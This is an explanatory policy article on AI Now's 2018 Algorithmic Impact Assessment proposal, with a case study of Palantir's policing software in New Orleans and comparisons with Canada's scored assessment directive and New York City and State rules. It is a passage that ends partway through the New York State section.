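# The AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal for Algorithmic Impact Assessments in public agencies

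## What the 2018 report proposed, step by step

An algorithmic impact assessment examines how an automated decision system is likely to affect people, ideally before anyone uses the system. An automated decision system includes software, data and the people who work with them, wherever the combination makes or supports decisions about people or places. Examples include a tool that rates defendants by their risk of reoffending and one that scores schoolteachers. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University, published a 22-page plan for how public agencies should carry out such assessments. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker wrote the plan. Schultz was at the university's law school, and Crawford and Whittaker also had posts at Microsoft and Google respectively, according to the title page of the *AI Now Report 2018* by Whittaker,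 Crawford and colleagues.

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) wrote *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* to address how little the public, and even some officials, knew about the automated systems that agencies used. Agencies were already using risk scores in criminal courts, crime-forecasting software and automated teacher evaluations, but few had any explicit duty to disclose this. Outsiders learned about these systems from journalists, researchers and public records requests, and the requests worked badly. When a media law class at the University of Maryland asked agencies in all fifty states about criminal risk assessment algorithms, the students sometimes had to explain to records officials what such an algorithm was.

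An outside company used a proprietary algorithm to rate teachers in Houston's school district. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district itself could see how the company calculated the scores or check that they were accurate. Seven teachers and their union sued. The AFT, the national teachers' union, announced that the district agreed in the settlement not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test or challenge.

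Reisman and colleagues give their proposal four policy goals. People should know which systems affect their lives, and agencies should become able to judge the systems they build or buy. Outside researchers should be able to audit those systems continually, and the public should have a real chance to respond to a system and, if necessary, dispute its use. Reisman described the second goal in friendlier terms in Apolitical's article *New York writes new rules to rein in government by algorithm*, saying that public servants are "in many ways the experts on their own processes" and that the point is to keep them aware of what their systems do.

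### Older kinds of impact assessment

Little of the proposed process was new. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement before going ahead with a major project, such as a highway, that would significantly affect the environment. The agency describes the likely effects, the public and outside experts comment, and officials consider the statement before deciding, though the law does not require them to choose the least harmful option. On its website, the AI Now Institute quoted a press description of its proposal as essentially an environmental impact report for government software. The report acknowledges that environmental impact statements have by no means solved environmental degradation, but credits them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science.

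The proposal also draws on privacy and human rights assessments, but it most closely resembles the data protection impact assessment, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires for risky uses of personal data. An organisation that finds a system to be high-risk must consult its data protection authority. Reisman and colleagues identify three gaps in this process: the organisation does not share the assessment with the public, no outside researcher reviews the system, and individuals have no built-in way to contest the outcome. The regulation allows agencies to publish their assessments but does not require it. These gaps explain much of the 2018 proposal's design, since an agency that only reports privately to a regulator leaves the people it scores no better off.

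### The seven parts

The first four parts are disclosures. The agency must make them in a fixed order, together or separately, before making a final decision to use a system. The public can respond after the disclosures.

| Part | Who does what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The agency publishes what it counts as an automated decision system | First, and at least once even if it believes it has none |
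| Public notice | The agency lists the systems it has and those it plans to acquire | Before it commits to a new system |
| Self-assessment | The agency evaluates errors, bias and harms, and says how it will deal with them | Before it commits |
| Researcher access | The agency publishes a plan; outside researchers then examine the system | Plan before it commits; access soon after deployment, for example within six months |
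| Public comment | Members of the public respond to the disclosures | After each disclosure or after all four |
| Challenge | Members of the public go to an oversight body or a court | After the comment period, if the agency refuses to put a problem right |
| Renewal | The agency repeats the process | On a regular schedule, for example every two years |

The report does not supply a universal definition of an automated decision system, because the right scope for a school board is wrong for a police force. Too broad a definition would make agencies assess their spell-checkers, while too narrow a one would leave out the software that assigns children to schools. For an education agency, the report suggests wording that covers any tool or statistical model used to evaluate an individual teacher's classroom performance, which would have included the Houston scores. Wording about individuals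 is not always enough, however. Some police software forecasts crime by location without profiling individuals, yet it can still send more patrols into the same poor neighbourhoods. The definition also has to cover the training data and the people who design and use the system, since a judge may read a risk score in ways its designers never intended. An agency that believes it has no such systems must still publish its definition, so that outsiders can see whether the claim depends on convenient wording.

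The simplest part is notice, in which the agency publishes each system's purpose and reach, the agency's internal rules for using it, and a timetable. Seattle had begun to do something similar for surveillance equipment, though by mid-March 2018 it had not started writing reports on the equipment it already owned. AI Now thinks even a bare list is worth having, because a journalist or researcher can then request records about a system by name instead of sending requests full of technical terms and hoping one matches.

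The agency does most of its work in the self-assessment. It examines how the system might be inaccurate or biased and whom it might hurt, then writes up the findings in detail for experts and in a plain summary for everyone else. It should talk to the affected communities before the formal comment period opens. It must also explain why the system will have a net positive effect on those communities, given their own goals. This is probably the most demanding requirement in the document. An agency could list a system's risks honestly without justifying the decision to buy it, but here it must justify the purchase to the people affected rather than to its own budget office.

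Reisman and colleagues ask agencies to look for two kinds of harm, a distinction Crawford had helped to draw in a 2017 conference paper. A harm of allocation denies a group a resource or an opportunity, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in a particular zip code. A harm of representation reinforces a group's subordinate standing even if nobody loses a loan or a job, as when Google's photo software labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Research on algorithmic bias had dealt mostly with allocation, which is easier to count. The authors expect agencies to have trouble with social and cultural harm, as planners have had in environmental review. In Corpus Christi, Texas, planners failed to foresee that a new highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents later won a multi-million-dollar settlement from the Federal Highway Administration.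 Such assessments tend to record the effects on the dominant culture and to miss or misread the rest, and the authors rely on notice and comment to correct that.

Outside researchers review the system because most people have neither the time nor the training to audit software, and because some faults do not show in any single case. For example, an explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 per cent of the people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men. Researchers can often work without the source code, using only the inputs, the outputs, a basic account of the algorithm, and training data or a record of past decisions. The agency keeps a public log of who has access and why. Affected communities can suggest researchers they trust, and the researchers publish their findings, after an embargo if necessary. The review normally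 takes place once the system is running, but anyone who thinks the agency's self-assessment is inadequate can use the comment period to request one before deployment.

The report gives little detail about the comment period and sets no minimum length for it. It slightly favors taking comments on the definition and the list of systems first, so that people don't have to debate audit procedures for a system they have only just heard of.

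The earlier steps have force only because the public can challenge the agency. A member of the public could object that the agency left out a system it should have listed, that its self-assessment missed an important concern, or that it let a vendor withhold too much as a trade secret. If the agency will not fix the problem, the complaint goes to an oversight body or straight to court. The report says this route should be strong enough to keep a system out of use when it fails to benefit the communities it affects. Renewing the assessment reopens both public comment and challenge, although an agency may simply update the old document if its system and circumstances have not changed much.

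### Before the contract, and whatever the source of the money

The practical reason for putting the review before the purchase is that an agency has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs a contract. It can then negotiate terms to address concerns about bias, rather than asking for changes as a favour once the contract is in force. Elected officials can also still reject the purchase without writing off money already spent. Reisman and colleagues use the purchasing procedure of New York City, which was then preparing a task force on automated decisions, as an example. The city's agencies already had to plan a purchase, invite bids, check the winner's background and get the contract approved, so an assessment could fit into those steps.

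Trade secrecy is the main issue to settle at that stage. AI Now accepts that vendors have real commercial secrets, but a system's existence, its purpose and the agency's own assessment of it are unlikely to be among them. At a minimum, the contract should require the vendor to waive secrecy over information relevant to accountability, such as how it tested and validated the system and whether the system performs worse for some groups than for others. If a vendor refuses any outside review, that refusal is useful information for the agency. AI Now also hopes that companies will compete for public contracts by being easy to audit, which is plausible where several firms sell similar products but less so where an agency depends on one.

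Purchasing rules, however, apply only to purchases. Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal homeland security grant, and police departments in New York and Los Angeles bought surveillance technology with money from private police foundations. The 2018 proposal would require an agency to assess a system before deploying it, regardless of how the agency acquired it.

Agencies can still acquire technology through grants. In 2026 the US Justice Department offered $300 million under its Model Cities Initiative for high-tech policing in cities and local governments of more than 100,000 people, on condition that local officials cooperate with federal deportation efforts, among other priorities. On 31 August New Orleans announced that it would not apply. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*, describes the preceding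 weeks of opposition from local activists, and one organiser credited residents with pushing the city to turn down the money. There was no formal assessment, but people knew about the offer before the city decided, which had not been the case with the donated software that New Orleans police used for six years.

### The Palantir system in New Orleans

On 23 February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave New Orleans free use of software from Palantir, a data-analysis company that started with money from the CIA's venture capital firm. Police analysts used it to trace links between people through arrest files, jail phone calls, gang records and cards recording whom officers had stopped. From those links they drew up a list of about 3,900 residents, roughly 1 per cent of the city, at the highest risk of shooting someone or being shot. The city used the software to help pick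 people for "call-ins", meetings where officials offered social services and job training and threatened full prosecution for any further offence. The reporter Ali Winston uncovered the agreement in February 2018 in an investigation for The Verge, also published by Type Investigations (2018). The agreement had never gone through public procurement. The mayor's office said the council did not have to approve it because no money changed hands, according to Government Technology's *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans*.

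Reisman and colleagues cite the case and argue that if the police had carried out an assessment first, the system would have faced more rigorous review, the city might have rejected it outright, and many of the problems might have come up without damaging public trust as much. This is a fairly large claim, and they do not explain in detail how an assessment would have had these effects. Anything more specific is inference from what reporters later found, and on that evidence some parts of the assessment would have helped much more than others.

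The definition might not have covered the system. Police officials denied in 2018 that they had been doing predictive policing. They described the software mainly as a quicker way to search records held in 16 separate databases, and one former analyst said that little had come of the risk assessments. The report's sample wording for criminal justice agencies covers tools for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. A list of people who might be shot, some of whom had never been defendants, could fall outside it. Publishing a definition would at least have made that argument public, though the council's ban on predictive policing in December 2020 suggests it would not have settled it. In The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition*, a local reporter found it unclear whether the ban applied to two other programmes the city had run. The council left the ban in place in July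 2022 while relaxing the rules on facial recognition, The Times-Picayune (2022) reported.

In New Orleans, notice would have changed the most. The council's president, Jason Williams, and the chair of its criminal justice committee, Susan Guidry, both learned of the city's predictive policing programme from reporters in its sixth year. Stanley (2018), who works on privacy at the American Civil Liberties Union, acknowledges in *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing* that Palantir and city officials mentioned the programme in public from time to time. He had heard a talk on it himself at a conference on big data. Busy council members do not go to such conferences, so he wants a regular procedure that puts these programmes in front of elected officials.

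A self-assessment would have had to address the more than 70,000 stop cards that officers filled in during 2011 and 2012, many about people they did not arrest. The police chief used the number of cards to measure performance. Based on police stops in other cities, Stanley thinks the cards very likely had a heavy racial bias, but nobody had to check for it before the cards went into the system. Winston reported bulk collection of social media posts, while Palantir's civil liberties engineer, Courtney Bowman, told Stanley there had been none. A written assessment in 2012 would have put an answer on record. In 2016, when a police analyst wanted to score individuals by number, Bowman warned him of "the veneer of quantitative certainty". A self-assessment is meant to collect such warnings, but this one stayed in a private email until a records request brought it out.

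The case for researcher access is stronger than the 2018 report made it, because outside researchers were already at work in New Orleans. Two University of Cincinnati professors, Nicholas Corsaro and Robin Engel, had evaluated the city's violence reduction strategy and helped design the police gang database. Type Investigations reported that neither knew the database was feeding Palantir's software. Homicides fell across the city after the strategy began, but Corsaro found no statistically significant decline in the targeted Central City neighbourhoods that coincided with the start date. With access to the system, the evaluators could have examined whether the software had anything to do with the result.

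There is no way to know what residents would have said in a comment period, but emails in The Lens' *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract* (2018) show how some officials felt about asking them. Months after the Palantir agreement ended, the next mayor's advisers were planning another tool to identify high-risk residents, this time to steer them towards social services. The criminologist who was to build it suggested public meetings "rather than repeat Palantir". One adviser replied that this sounded "VERY time intensive and painful", and a member of the mayor's staff doubted that they had the capacity to do it well. The objection has some merit, since those involved were mostly unpaid volunteers with full-time jobs, and Reisman and colleagues say little about who would run the meetings.

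In March 2018 Kentrell Hickerson, who was serving a prison sentence for racketeering and drug conspiracy, contested his convictions on the ground that prosecutors had never disclosed any Palantir material about him, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program* (2018). The district attorney's office replied that the software had played no part in the case. Hickerson's lawyer could raise the question only after the press had revealed that the software existed. Under the 2018 proposal, someone could have contested the system itself before it was used in any prosecution.

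Finally, the renewal step would have covered the system's results, which did not exist yet in 2012. The city extended the agreement three times. On a two-year cycle, the police would have had to defend the system again in 2014 and 2016, by which time the early drop in killings had faded and the call-ins had become rare. Of the 308 people who attended a call-in between October 2012 and March 2017, seven completed vocational training and 32 found work at some point through a referral, while police detained 50 afterwards. Those figures would have been hard to describe as a net benefit to the people on the list.

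The phrase "possibly rejected outright" doesn't specify who would have done the rejecting. New Orleans has a strong mayor, and its council had no power to approve police contracts or policies. Completing the seven parts would have informed the council but not given it a vote. By contrast, when the council took up the later ordinance, it kept the bans but cut the first draft's approval procedures and regular reporting for the whole surveillance system.

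### Difficulties the authors admit, and what they leave open

Reisman and colleagues acknowledge the most obvious risk, which is that without oversight an assessment could become a box-ticking exercise. They compare this to a common complaint about workplace training on sexual harassment. They rely on the right of challenge to prevent it. They also worry that auditing will become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities who help them, who might end up monitoring government software without pay. In-house auditors would be paid, but they could come to share the interests of the agency that employs them.

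The report's remedy for both problems is funding and some independence from the agency. A legislature could fund an independent oversight body for the whole government, similar to an inspector general's office, to support research and community engagement. It could also set aside money for outside auditors or support community review boards that help steer research proposals. The report presents these as options without choosing any, which is understandable in a document meant for cities, states and federal agencies alike. But this leaves no one named to enforce the scheme, and the rest of it depends on enforcement. In a city without an oversight body, an agency would answer only to people who could afford to sue.

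*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* also offers no scoring method. It does call for agencies to standardise the issues they examine, but two agencies could still assess the same product and reach results that nobody can compare. It also sets no threshold for refusing a system. An agency must argue that its system will do more good than harm to the people it affects, and a court or oversight body may disagree, but the report does not specify how much harm is too much, or how a judge should weigh a small fall in shootings against a few thousand names on a police list.

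## Canada's scored questionnaire and how it has worked

Canada's federal government uses a scoring method, which the 2018 proposal lacked. Before using an automated decision system, a federal department must complete an online questionnaire, the Canadian AIA, which scores the answers and assigns an impact level from I to IV. The level determines, among other things, whether outside experts must review the system and whether a person must make the final decision.

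### How much Canada took from AI Now

Canadian officials were working on some kind of risk test more than four months before AI Now published its report in April 2018. Staff of the Treasury Board, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, began drafting the white paper *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada* in July 2017 and were finishing it the following April (Government of Canada, 2018). According to the version history, on 21 November 2017 they removed a "risk test appendix" because it belonged in a directive. The April text describes a planned tool to help departments decide how far to automate a programme, and suggests that oversight could depend on the resulting risk score.

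The white paper does not mention AI Now, and *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* does not cite it. Noel Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Treasury Board's secretariat, wrote the latter paper later in 2018 to propose workshops at NIPS, a machine learning conference. By then Canada's tool shared its name and some of its goals with AI Now's proposal. Corriveau wanted to make departments better at evaluating their systems, to recommend suitable oversight, and to open the systems to "public consultation and external review". The first and last of these goals are close to what AI Now had asked for. Canadian officials may well have read AI Now's report, but the evidence for this is the similarity between the two approaches, and the scoring seems to have been the officials' own idea.

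Corriveau also favoured the assessment because it would be evidence of due diligence, which could limit the state's legal liability. Another reason was that an electronic survey would replace the long written assessments of the past and give researchers a standard way to compare what departments were automating. Corriveau called the scoring "currently our greatest challenge". The team had built two scoring systems and considered neither optimal.

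### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The questionnaire is compulsory under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The Directive works as an order from the Treasury Board to the departments under it, not as a statute, and cites section 7 of the Financial Administration Act as its authority (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2021). The assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme is normally responsible for compliance. Possible consequences of non-compliance range from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat, reported that the Secretariat had not yet taken any disciplinary action.

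The Directive covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The technology need not involve AI, and it is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Directive covers software that scores a client, summarises a file for an officer or sorts applications by machine-generated criteria. It does not cover spam filters or programs that apply an age limit taken directly from the regulations.

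About 97 institutions have to comply, but the Canada Revenue Agency and the Canadian Armed Forces are exempt. National security systems are also exempt, although under the guide, departments should still follow as many of the requirements as they safely can. Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them.

The Treasury Board has amended the Directive several times. The 2021 version applied only to services for people outside government and called for a review of the rules every six months. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended it to internal matters such as hiring and changed the reviews to every two years. The amendments also required departments to publish both the assessment and the findings of the expert review before launching a system. This requirement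 fixed two problems that Bitar and colleagues had pointed out. Until then, departments could keep the experts' findings to themselves, and the Directive was unclear about when they had to release the assessment.

In a fourth review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments test systems for possible human rights infringements, record complaints and cases where officers override the system, and have the outside experts examine the assessment as well as the software. The draft also removed the duty to release government-owned source code and the section on the consequences of non-compliance. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page, officials planned to publish the new text in late spring 2025. The May 2026 instructions for the questionnaire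 refer to duties that the 2023 text lacked, such as approving each updated assessment, so at least part of the draft is now in force.

The safeguards increase with the impact level. The main ones in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* are as follows, with the score for each level:

| Impact level | Score | Outside review | Who may make the final decision | Approval to operate |
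|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | One expert | The system | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | One expert | Only a person | Head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Two experts | Only a person | Treasury Board |

The experts can be academics, government specialists, researchers from non-governmental organisations or paid contractors. Instead of using experts, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. From Level II upwards, it must tell people in advance that an automated system will be used in the decision and explain any refusal to the person concerned. From Level III, it must also publish a plain description of how the system works and the results of any audit. The requirements increase most between Levels II and III, because at Level III a person must make the final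 decision and the head of the department must approve the system.

### How the score works

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
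| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |

Data carries slightly more weight than impact, which includes effects on people's rights, health and income. A system with the worst possible scores for impact and type of decision, and no points for anything else, would have 60 points out of 169, or about 36 per cent, which is only Level II. A real system is unlikely to score this way, but the example shows how much the level depends on factors other than effects on people.

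The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are worth up to 77 points. If a department gets at least 80 per cent of the points, which means 62 or more, the tool reduces the raw impact score by 15 per cent. If it gets fewer, the score is not reduced.

A system with a raw score of 90 out of 169 is at 53 per cent, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which is Level II. With 61 points, it stays at 90 and Level III. Under the 2023 safeguards, that one-point difference determines whether the system can decide cases by itself. The same is true for any raw score from 86 to 99.

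Departments fill in the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the second result. A department that scores Level III the first time can therefore add mitigation measures until it reaches 62 points, and then launch at Level II. The added measures may be useful, and the tool is supposed to encourage them. But the scoring lets a department substitute an audit trail or a privacy assessment for an official who has to make the decision, even though these safeguards serve different purposes.

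Departments are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it does not know it has. On risk questions, however, a department that does not know whether its system poses a particular risk gets the same score as one that has checked and found the lowest level of risk.

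### What departments have published

Departments were slow to start and had published five assessments by the third review. Bitar and colleagues attributed this to the exemption for older systems and the diversion of staff to the COVID-19 response, and suggested that many institutions may not have known about the Directive. By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*).

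Kaye interviewed two of the officials who run the tool, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who also co-wrote the third review. Hall's main argument for the score is that it makes requirements stricter for riskier systems. Both officials said that assessments were better when lawyers and subject specialists worked on them alongside technical staff. Information technology departments often ran the early ones, and Deshaies doubted that computer specialists with no background in law or human rights were equipped to do so. He thought quality had improved over five years but admitted that it still varied. Departments do not have to work with his team, though he said that assessments tend to be more robust when they do. The officials' case is reasonable, but they are responsible for the tool and did not offer a measure of quality.

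The federal government released its first public AI Register in November 2025, giving a broader view of its systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. They counted the systems' users, developers and data sources, and coded the descriptions by hand for what they disclosed about the software, the organisation around it and the judgement of its staff. Few entries showed a completed assessment. They also cite an earlier register from Western University, in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment.

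These figures do not show how many departments broke the rules. In the federal Register, 44 per cent of the systems were still in development, and many of the rest translate documents, answer staff questions or help with legal research without making decisions about people. Das and colleagues also studied the descriptions of the systems and did not audit the systems themselves.

Some individual entries are more worrying than the totals. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the Register. The scope guide lists fuzzy matching for officers among the uses the Directive covers. The tool may still be exempt because of its age or security role, but Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the Register about how officers treat its flags.

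Das and colleagues also noticed that Chinook was missing. The immigration department has used this Microsoft Excel-based tool since 2018 to condense visa files for officers, and immigration lawyers have blamed it for generic refusals. The department maintains that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. Das and colleagues treat its absence as an example of how definitions can exclude a system from scrutiny. They may be right about the Register, but the Directive covers tools that summarise files for officers whether or not they are AI. Chinook is more likely to be exempt from the Directive because it came into use two years before the cut-off, so the department would have to assess it only after a significant modification.

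### The visa triage assessment

The most detailed study of a single assessment concerns another immigration system, which sorts temporary resident visa applications from people outside Canada. It places the applications in tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but it does not refuse anyone. An officer still screens each applicant for admissibility and makes the final decision, without seeing the system's rules or analysis. The department's assessment rated the system Level II overall and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

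*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment and the accompanying expert review with what applicants wrote online. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. The department said it had procedures for testing for bias, fixing data problems and logging when officers overrode the system, but repeatedly noted that the documents were not public. It gave little detail about which features of an application the system used or how it defined the tiers. The assessment covered gender bias but had little on nationality or applicants' finances.

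The expert review was more informative. The National Research Council, a federal research body, identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and praised its transparency. The council proposed trying more complex models, but the department declined because they would have been harder to explain. This suggests that the need to account for the system had some effect on its design.

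To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration in September 2025. They used software to group the posts into 42 topics, then closely read the three topics specifically about temporary resident visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the posts. Applicants were trying to work out how much money was enough, whether a US visa would help and how long they would wait. One described a friend who had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover and was refused for insufficient funds. Another was pregnant and needed to decide whether to reapply for her parents to come before the birth. The researchers conclude that the official rating leaves out the harm that waiting does to people's jobs and families.

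The posts are weak evidence about the triage system itself, because officers issue all the refusals, the posters could not tell how the software had sorted their applications, and the study does not compare waiting times with those from before the system existed. The study has stronger evidence that the published documents do not answer applicants' questions. For example, the full assessment does not explain what places an application in the slow tier.

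Lawyers have got more out of the assessments. According to Kaye, the immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information about the systems that handle the cases of clients of William Tao, an immigration and refugee lawyer in British Columbia. Tao suggested to her that these systems are profoundly changing the daily work of lawyers like him. The most useful disclosure was an analysis of how a triage tool for an international youth work programme affected different groups, which the department published alongside its assessment of the tool. Tao and other lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants, which is more useful to a lawyer than an impact level.

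### Canada's scheme and the seven parts

Canada's scheme includes some version of most parts of the 2018 proposal, but it is weakest where the public would take part.

| Part | What Canada requires |
|---|---|
| Definition | One definition for all departments, limited to administrative decisions |
| Public notice | The department publishes the assessment before launch and, from Level II, notifies the people affected |
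| Self-assessment | A scored questionnaire, mostly with closed questions |
| Researcher access | From Level II, one or two experts whom the department consults before launch |
| Public comment | No comment period |
| Challenge | People can contest a decision about themselves |
| Renewal | The department updates the assessment on its own schedule and after changes to the system |

With a single definition, departments don't have to write their own, and the public doesn't have to argue with each department about it. But because the definition covers only decisions about clients, it would probably exclude software that forecasts crime by location, which AI Now specifically wanted agencies to consider.

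AI Now wanted the public to hear about a system before the agency committed to buying it. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers before procurement, but they can wait to publish the assessment until just before launch, when most of the money has probably been spent. Canada is closer to the proposal on vendors' secrecy. Under the 2023 text, the government keeps the right to test proprietary software and to let outsiders audit it, but researchers have no right of their own to ask for access.

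Since 2023 the questionnaire has asked why a department wants to automate, but the department does not have to show a net benefit to the affected communities. Four of the mitigation questions, worth 10 of the 77 points, are about consultation. A department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 points, or 87 per cent, and receive the full reduction in its score.

In its 2018 white paper, the Government of Canada acknowledged that no organisation had a clear mandate to handle complaints about biased data or the design of algorithms, and suggested an advisory board or a permanent body with its own staff. The 2023 Directive mentions an advisory board only as one possible source of expert reviewers. A visa applicant can contest a refusal through any route the law provides, but the Directive has no procedure for contesting the triage system's Level II rating.

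## Impact assessment rules in the United States and Europe

### New York City's task force

New York City, the first audience for the 2018 proposal, had already considered a blunter disclosure rule. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and let members of the public test those systems. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft called for a public list of systems with a description of each. By December, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), negotiators had removed every disclosure requirement. The council voted 47 to 0 for the remaining measure, a task force to make recommendations.

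AI Now urged the task force early in 2018 to take up impact assessments. Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the members in May, including Meredith Whittaker, a co-author of the 2018 proposal. Among other things, the law asked them to recommend how people could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could determine whether a system disproportionately affected a protected group, and what the city should publish about each system. The city did not have to follow their advice, or to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with police operations.

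The task force had trouble learning which systems it was meant to regulate. At a council hearing in April 2019, nearly a year after the mayor had named the members, the chairs admitted that the group had not reviewed any system in use in the city, although members from outside government had repeatedly asked for examples. The city did not plan to produce a list, so AI Now published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. By the time it reported in November, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) had looked at four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

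The group spent much of its time on the law's definition, which covered any computerised algorithm that helped to make a decision. This arguably included adding up a column in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted to keep the wording broad to avoid missing anything important, while others thought it would create too much work for agencies. They never agreed on a replacement, but they proposed criteria for deciding which systems deserved attention first, such as the size of the possible effects on people, the use of personal data and how easily staff could explain the system. This is a reasonable way around the problem, but officials still have to decide what counts as high priority.

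The task force recommended a central office to write guidelines for agencies. Agencies would then assess their highest-priority systems for disproportionate impact, at a minimum by comparing outcomes and error rates across groups. They could bring in outside experts, and would hear from affected communities where this was lawful and "operationally feasible". The city would publish information about the systems after a legal and security review. If an assessment found harm, officials would meet to draw up an action plan, but the agency would not have to stop using the system. Some members wanted the office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, and the report included only the functions everyone could accept.

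The task force's own public meetings show how difficult public comment can be. At the first forum, the chairs ended the comment period 30 minutes early after people began asking about public education and access to the meetings. Few people came to a session at a Queens library, which the task force never advertised on its website despite a council member's request. The task force found that many communities had more urgent concerns, and that discussions went better when they started from a policy people already cared about. For example, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex, testified because their landlord planned to install face recognition at the entrance. A notice about that plan is likely to draw more people than a forum on automated decision systems.

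AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes* on 4 December 2019 with a coalition of advocates and researchers. They called it a shadow report, but they wrote it before the city's official report came out and did not review that report. Their recommendations were much more specific than the city's. Agencies would consult affected people several times before acquiring or finishing a system, and the public could challenge a decision to leave a system off the official list. Residents who asked for an explanation would get one within 20 days, or within five business days if the decision concerned something critical such as benefits. If a system caused harm, the agency would have to stop using it immediately if a comparable manual process existed, or otherwise redesign it with people from the affected group.

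The coalition also suggested that an agency should have to justify a system publicly if its rate of selecting or affecting a protected group "varies by four-fifths or more". The coalition probably meant the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If a system approves 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another, the second rate is half the first, which is low enough to be a warning sign under the employment rule. Read literally, the coalition's wording would not require the agency to justify this system, because the rates differ by less than four-fifths.

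De Blasio responded to the official report by creating the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report and directed policy research at AI Now, called this an attempt "to seem like they did something" (Nextgov, *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, 2019). Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that the new oversight did not cover the police's investigative tools, such as Patternizr, a program for finding crime patterns.

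On 25 November 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that City & State (2025) counted as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chairs the technology committee, said agencies had been "left to guess their way through AI", according to the New York City Council (2025). One of her bills would set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them. Another would require the office to publish a list of the AI systems it had assessed. The office would also run a public platform for comments and questions about individual tools and set up a complaints procedure, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), which listed the bill as awaiting the mayor's signature.

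This is closer to the 2018 proposal than anything the task force recommended, because it combines notice, assessment, comment and complaints. Unlike the proposal, it has a central office do the assessment, and that office may be more willing than the agency to find fault with a purchase.

### New York State's assessments

New York State has twice enacted a duty to assess automated systems and then repealed it before it took effect. The first version was the New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act. It covered state agencies' use of automated decision-making to deliver public benefits, or in ways that would materially affect people's rights, liberties, safety or welfare. The definition excluded spreadsheets and spell-checkers, which had caused the city's task force much difficulty. A trained person with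 authority to change the outcome would have had to review the system's decisions.

The agency would conduct or commission the assessment, and a person responsible for the human review would sign it. The assessment would cover the system's purpose, design and training data, and report on tests for accuracy, bias, security risks and foreseeable misuse. The agency would send it to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers at least 30 days before launch. It would also publish the assessment on its website and explain how it had decided on any redactions, which could be made for reasons such as privacy or security. The agency would repeat the assessment at least every two years, the interval AI Now had given as an example, and before any change that might alter the system's results.

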